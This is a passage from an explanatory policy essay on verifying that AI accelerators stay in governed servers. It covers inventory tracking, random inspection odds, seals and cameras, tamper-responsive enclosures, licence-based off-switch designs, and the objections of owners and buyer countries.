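| A different accelerator in the same position | The manufacturer replaced the unit under warranty | The manufacturer's record of both serial numbers |
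| Nothing, because the BMC itself is silent | The server is off, or its network has failed | A later report, or a visit |

A broken PCIe card may still report the serial number in its identity memory. This helps a regulator tell some failures from removals, but an owner can always say that a missing card lost power.

An owner can also cut the BMC's connection to the regulator. Petrie and Aarne suggest that each accelerator should frequently send an "all OK" signal, so that a missed signal prompts an investigation. But signals can be missed for many ordinary reasons. If each of 10,000 accelerators missed one daily signal a year, the regulator would have to investigate about 27 cases a day. Ignoring the first few missed signals would remove most of these cases, but it would also give an owner a few extra days before an investigation began.

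### Repairs and warranty returns

Accelerators fail and manufacturers replace them, so a large data center always has some missing. If 5% of accelerators need replacement each year, a cluster of 10,000 would lose 500 a year, or about ten a week. An owner who secretly diverted another 100 over the year would raise the weekly average to about twelve, which is within normal variation, so a regulator who only counted absences would probably not notice.

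A regulator can distinguish a faulty accelerator from a diverted one by whether it reaches the manufacturer, so each case should stay open until the manufacturer confirms that it has received the unit with that serial number. Manufacturers can do this kind of tracing, as Gigabyte showed when it matched the rack in Shanghai to a shipment to Malaysia. Owners who scrap a unit should have to send it back or let a witness see it destroyed, because otherwise owners who divert units would routinely claim to have scrapped them.

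If each return takes 30 days, about 41 of the 10,000 accelerators are on their way to the manufacturer at any moment, and an owner could use a diverted unit for most of a month before its absence looked suspicious.

The Chip Security Act would face the same difficulty. The March 2026 text that Rehman quotes requires reports to the Bureau of Industry and Security whenever a security mechanism fails to confirm that a product has not been diverted. It allows "reasonable time" to check or repair the mechanism first, and the Commerce Department would have to decide how long that is. The bill would also let the department record the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman thinks this should be compulsory. An independent list would help inspectors, who otherwise have only the owner's inventory to check against. Ansari compares such a registry to nuclear material accounting and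 considers it achievable in the near term.

### Random inspection

Inspectors do not need to see every accelerator. Suppose an owner has removed a share p of the units, and inspectors check k of them at random. The chance that any one unit is present is 1 − p, and the chance that all k are present is about (1 − p)^k. The chance of finding at least one missing is therefore about

1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 1% and k is 100, this gives 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%.

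| Share removed | Chance with 100 checks | Chance with 300 checks | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 1% | 63% | 95% | 299 |
| 5% | 99.4% | Over 99.9% | 59 |

The number of checks needed to detect a removal depends mainly on the share of accelerators removed and very little on the size of the cluster. About 300 checks are enough to detect the removal of 1% of the accelerators from a cluster of 10,000 or 100,000. But 100 missing accelerators are 1% of the smaller cluster and only 0.1% of the larger one, so the owner of a larger cluster can hide the same number more easily.

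The inspectors' 63% chance of finding a missing unit can deter removal if finding one leads to a full count and the owner then has to pay for everything that is missing. In the earlier example of a B300 baseboard, removal stopped being profitable when the chance of being caught exceeded 61%, even if the owner lost only the value of the accelerators.

Inspectors have to count in the units that an owner would move, whether single modules or whole baseboards. A cluster of 10,000 SXM modules has 1,250 servers. If the owner takes about 100 modules by moving whole baseboards, only 1% of the servers are affected. Inspectors who open 100 servers then have a 63% chance of finding an affected one, even though those servers should hold 800 modules. If the owner instead takes one module from each of 100 servers, 8% of the servers are affected, and the chance rises above 99.9%. Moving whole baseboards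 is therefore harder to detect, and it is also more useful for training large models.

The formula assumes that inspectors always recognise a removal. If they miss half of the cases they check, perhaps because they accept false repair records, 100 checks have only a 39% chance of detecting the removal of 1% of the accelerators. Four inspections a year, each with 100 checks and no missed cases, would have a 98% chance of detecting it, provided the accelerators stay missing.

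Inspections also have to be random or at very short notice, as Rehman urges. Inspectors could choose the sample after they arrive and have each selected accelerator sign a new random number. They would also need to open some of the servers, because a signature proves that the accelerator exists but not that it is in that server. Opening a server interrupts its work. Ansari rates physical inspection as deployable now but notes that it is labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring.

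### Seals, cameras and staff

Seals and cameras can reveal removals that happen between inspectors' visits. Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting the tamper-evident seals and round-the-clock video that inspectors use for nuclear materials, and note that data centers usually have cameras already. A seal across the joint between a baseboard and its chassis would break if someone removed the board. If technicians could still reach the fans and drives, most routine repairs would leave the seal intact. Video could show who opened which rack, and inspectors could compare it with the repair log.

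Somebody may be able to defeat a particular seal, and Petrie and Aarne mention some Cold War designs that could be defeated. They think it would be difficult to defeat the seals on a large fraction of a data center's accelerators without being detected. An owner who wants to remove only a few accelerators has a better chance of avoiding detection.

People can also provide evidence of removal. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes whistleblower programs and staff interviews as two of six ways to check compliance. Both have precedents and need little new technology, but their effectiveness depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain. They work best for detecting large removals, because two trusted employees could move a few PCIe cards but not a thousand baseboards.

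Location checks can help show that an accelerator has not left the country, but they cannot detect a move to the next rack. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge and times the signed reply. Because the signals cannot travel faster than light, the delay limits how far away the chip can be. A reply that takes one millisecond could come from anywhere within about 150 kilometres. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

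### Enclosures that record or react to tampering

A tamper-evident enclosure shows that somebody has opened it. A tamper-responsive enclosure also erases secret keys or destroys the accelerator. Either kind ties an accelerator to a controller only if it contains both. If an enclosure holds a single module and the rule is in the server's BMC, the owner can move the module to another server without opening the enclosure.

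Petrie and Aarne consider enclosures ranging in size from a single chip to a rack or even a data center. Larger ones are quicker to design because they don't have to fit closely around each type of accelerator. But they contain more parts that can fail, and for security it would be best never to open them. The next table uses the illustrative failure rate of 5% a year.

| What the enclosure holds | Accelerators | Server BMC inside? | Chance that at least one accelerator fails within a year |
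|---|---|---|---|
| One module | 1 | No | 5% |
| An NVL72 compute tray | 4 | Yes | 19% |
| An eight-GPU server | 8 | Yes | 34% |
| An NVL72 rack | 72 | Yes | 98% |

A module enclosure would need its own governed processor. A rack that nobody may open would almost certainly contain a dead GPU within a year. Petrie and Aarne suggest including spare accelerators so that the system can keep running when a few fail. This is easier in an NVL72, whose GPUs all connect through switches, than in a grid of Google TPUs, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between the others.

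Whether an operator can afford spares depends on the failure rate. At 5% a year, about 81% of accelerators survive four years, so an operator would need 88 to have 72 left, or 22% more. At 1% a year, 75 would be enough, or 4% more. Petrie and Aarne guess that AI developers would consider a 5% cost increase a significant burden if regulations required it, and a 20% increase if the scheme had high-level support. A rack sealed for four years therefore looks affordable at the lower failure rate but hard to justify at the higher one. Tray enclosures avoid much of this problem because technicians can replace a sealed tray and repair the old one at a trusted facility.

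An enclosure has to let out the heat of chips that use 1,200 watts or more. Petrie and Aarne describe a barrier between the chip and its cooler, which has to be very thin and conduct heat very well, and a barrier around both, which can be thicker but has to let air or liquid through. For air cooling, they suggest a metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path into the enclosure, with radio sensors to detect changes in the foam. For liquid cooling, a sealed loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a second loop outside.

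A tamper-responsive enclosure can have a fine conductor running through its walls. Cutting or drilling through a wall changes the conductor's electrical properties, which triggers the response. Other sensors can detect sudden changes in temperature or voltage. The sensors need a battery because someone removing an accelerator will normally switch off the power first. A tamper-evident enclosure probably needs no battery and is simpler to build.

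A false alarm from a tamper-evident enclosure requires a visit from an inspector, but one from a tamper-responsive enclosure can destroy the hardware. Suppose 10,000 GPUs are in sealed trays of four, and 1% of the trays destroy their GPUs by mistake each year. The owner would lose 100 GPUs a year, worth $7 million at $70,000 each. Many trays might also have false alarms at the same time, because a cooling failure would heat them together and could set off their sensors as an attack would.

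A milder response to tampering is to erase the private key that the chip uses to sign statements. The design by Petrie and colleagues does this and makes permanent destruction optional. An accelerator without its key can still compute, but it can no longer prove its identity, so it would fail the next inspection. After a false alarm, a trusted facility would have to check the accelerator and give it a new key, which is much cheaper than replacing it.

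Existing products are somewhat encouraging. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in 2025, four devices had the highest rating under FIPS 140, a US government standard for security hardware. Nobody had publicly broken any of them, though somebody had broken an older device from IBM, one of the makers. These devices protect cryptographic processors, so engineers would have to adapt the protection to the size and heat of AI accelerators. Baker and colleagues say tamper-proof server enclosures still need to be designed and manufactured.

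Petrie and Aarne think states could probably defeat the best current enclosures but cannot estimate the cost per device. That cost matters for a large cluster because an enclosure that takes a laboratory a week per tray to defeat would protect most of the cluster for years, while one that takes a technician an hour per tray would protect very little.

Enclosures can in principle be fitted around accelerators already in use. The owner has to hand over the hardware for fitting, and the server maker should agree to honour the warranty afterwards. A retrofit can include capacitors that destroy the chip with a surge of voltage. Another method of disabling the chip permanently changes thousands of tiny elements inside it, but the designer has to include those elements from the start.

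### Accelerators that need permission to run

Removing an accelerator from its server is risky, even without a sealed box, if the accelerator stops working when it doesn't get regular permission. O'Gara and colleagues call this design offline licensing. The accelerator accepts a signed licence for a limited time or amount of work, and needs a new one when that licence runs out. Current management standards do not require accelerators to fail closed in this way.

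**Signed firmware on existing chips.** A manufacturer could add a licence check through a firmware update. Accelerators with secure boot reject code that the manufacturer has not signed, and those with rollback protection reject older versions after an update. Petrie and Aarne add that a regulator could make each licence conditional on evidence that the owner has followed the rules. Ansari describes a version from the research organisation RAND in which a GPU without a valid licence runs at 1% of its normal performance.

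An update can reach accelerators that owners already have, but only if the owners install it, and an owner planning to remove an accelerator would refuse. Inspectors could identify the old firmware by attestation, and the manufacturer could withhold support from anyone who kept it, but neither measure would stop the accelerator from working. The method also needs help from whoever signs the firmware, usually the chip designer. However, several companies supply parts with their own firmware, and Petrie and Aarne think help from one of them might be enough.

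**Off-switches in new chips.** A licence check in firmware happens in only a few places, where a skilled attacker might interfere with it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading thousands of small "security blocks" across the chip instead. Each block performs a simple but essential task, such as adding numbers or routing data, and stops when its allowance runs out. To unlock a chip, an attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits they control.

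A block gets a new allowance in four steps:

1. It generates a random number and sends it out, probably through the chip's owner.
2. The authorizer signs a licence for that number with a private key.
3. The block checks the signature with a public key built into its circuits.
4. If the signature is valid, the block adds to its allowance, which falls with each operation it performs.

The random number prevents an owner from using the same licence twice. The chip stores only the public key, so an attacker who examined the chip would not find the private key needed to produce licences.

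Petrie estimates that each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of an H100. Ansari suspects that protecting the blocks against attacks that measure power use or disturb the voltage would require more transistors. Even at three times the size, 10,000 blocks would take up only about 1.5% of the chip.

The main adversary in Petrie's analysis is a secret project with $1 billion that wants to unlock at least 10,000 chips, a budget of up to $100,000 per chip. Moving a B300 baseboard costs about $7,200 per GPU. The design exists only on paper so far, but if it met its goal, breaking the chip would be far harder than moving it out of a governed server.

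The allowance falls to zero whenever the chip loses power. An owner has to switch an accelerator off to move it, so it would need a new licence before it could work in its new host. However, the security blocks cannot detect which server they are in. If the owner requested a licence from the new host and the authorizer granted it, the chip would run normally.

The authorizer therefore needs a way to detect that an accelerator has been removed. It could refuse licences for accelerators whose serial numbers governed servers report missing or inspectors cannot find. If licences lasted a week, those accelerators would stop working within a week of the refusal. The authorizer could also require a signed report from a governed BMC with each licence request, but it would need proof that the BMC and the accelerator were physically in the same server.

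Off-switch blocks cannot go into chips that already exist, and they need the chip designer's full cooperation.

| Method | Works on chips already deployed? | Whose cooperation it needs | Effect on a removed accelerator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory and inspection | Yes | The owner, plus the manufacturer for return records | Keeps working, but somebody may notice |
| Tamper-evident enclosure | Yes, once a design exists | The owner and the server maker | Keeps working, with evidence left behind |
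| Tamper-responsive enclosure | In principle | The owner and the server maker, and the chip designer for built-in destruction | Loses its keys or stops for good |
| Licence check in firmware | Yes, if the owner installs it | The chip designer or a component maker | Stops or slows when its licence ends |
| Off-switch blocks | No | The chip designer | Stops until it gets a new licence |

### Whether evidence is enough

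Ansari argues for tamper evidence by comparing an accelerator scheme to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which combines records of nuclear material with site visits, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images. Together, these measures make it hard for a country to divert uranium secretly, though none of them physically prevents it. Similarly, an accelerator scheme would succeed if any large removal left signs that inspectors could find.

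This standard has practical advantages. Inspections and trade records are available now, unlike hardware off-switches, and a mistaken report does less damage than a mistaken shutdown.

Evidence of removal is less useful when a party breaks its promise openly. A country might promise never to train a model above a certain size, then withdraw from the agreement a year later and move its accelerators to other servers. Inspectors would know at once but could not stop the training. This is why Petrie and Aarne want self-disabling hardware for guarantees about future use.

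The argument depends on how much an owner can do between discovery and a response. Diverted uranium often needs further processing before it is useful in a weapon, which gives other countries time to react, but an accelerator baseboard can be running again on the day somebody moves it. Moving a large cluster might take months, but the first accelerators would be running long before the last ones moved.

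Self-disabling hardware does not guarantee safety, because a state could probably open some enclosures without triggering the disabling mechanism. But the state would have to defeat the protection on every tray or chip, whereas tamper evidence alone would let it start computing immediately.

Evidence of removal may be a sufficient standard for companies that depend on future orders, and for a treaty that only requires checks on past training runs. Export controls on buyers who may disappear need accelerators that stop working when removed, and so does a promise that must hold after a country withdraws. For accelerators already in use, evidence is the only standard a government could apply soon without the chip designer's help.

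### Objections from owners and buyer countries

Owners object first to the security risk. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a US policy group, argues that even the location checks in the Chip Security Act would create new vulnerabilities in the United States and allied countries. An off-switch would carry greater risks. Petrie acknowledges that anyone who destroyed every copy of the licensing keys would permanently disable the chips, and anyone who stole the keys could license chips without limit. The proposed defences include keeping backups in several places, using separate keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to act together to use a key.

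Ordinary faults could also stop legitimate work. A flaw in the security blocks might halt chips. A network failure could delay new licences, so Petrie recommends making them valid for days and planning to deliver them by satellite or on a physical storage device. Some secure data centers have no outside connection. Their owners might not want to send out even the roughly 10 kilobytes of random numbers needed for a request, because the data could conceal stolen information.

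Buyer countries have a political objection to remote disablement, which Ansari explains would give a few chip-producing states, above all the United States, control over infrastructure that other countries depend on. The comparison with the IAEA does not answer this objection, because the agency works with its members' consent and cannot switch off a reactor. Ansari therefore considers remote disablement politically speculative, whatever its technical prospects. Strict controls might also encourage a rival country to develop its own chips faster, and the scheme would not cover those accelerators.

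Several proposals would divide the authority among governments. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring more than one party to approve any enforcement action. A licensed accelerator stops by default, so if five governments all had to sign each licence, any one of them could shut down everybody's accelerators by refusing. If one signature were enough, a single friendly government could keep a violator's accelerators running. Requiring three of the five signatures would prevent any one government from doing either. Ansari notes that nobody has yet designed such an arrangement in detail.

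US lawmakers have considered both approaches. Reuters reported that Representative Bill Foster planned a bill to prevent chips from starting if they lacked a proper export licence. The Chip Security Act, which Foster now cosponsors, is milder. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that a draft of the act avoided mandatory kill switches and prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process. The draft left measures such as slowing chips down for a later feasibility study. According to Rehman, the March 2026 text might not make stronger mechanisms compulsory until about four years after the bill passes, or late 2030 at the earliest, if the government used all the time allowed.

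Some buyers might still accept an off-switch in exchange for better access. A government that would otherwise get no advanced accelerators, for example, might prefer licensed ones. O'Gara and colleagues suggest reliable control over exported chips could reduce the need to extend export restrictions to more countries. But they expect regulators would need extremely high confidence in the hardware before lifting existing restrictions, so the first countries to accept an off-switch could wait a long time for better access.
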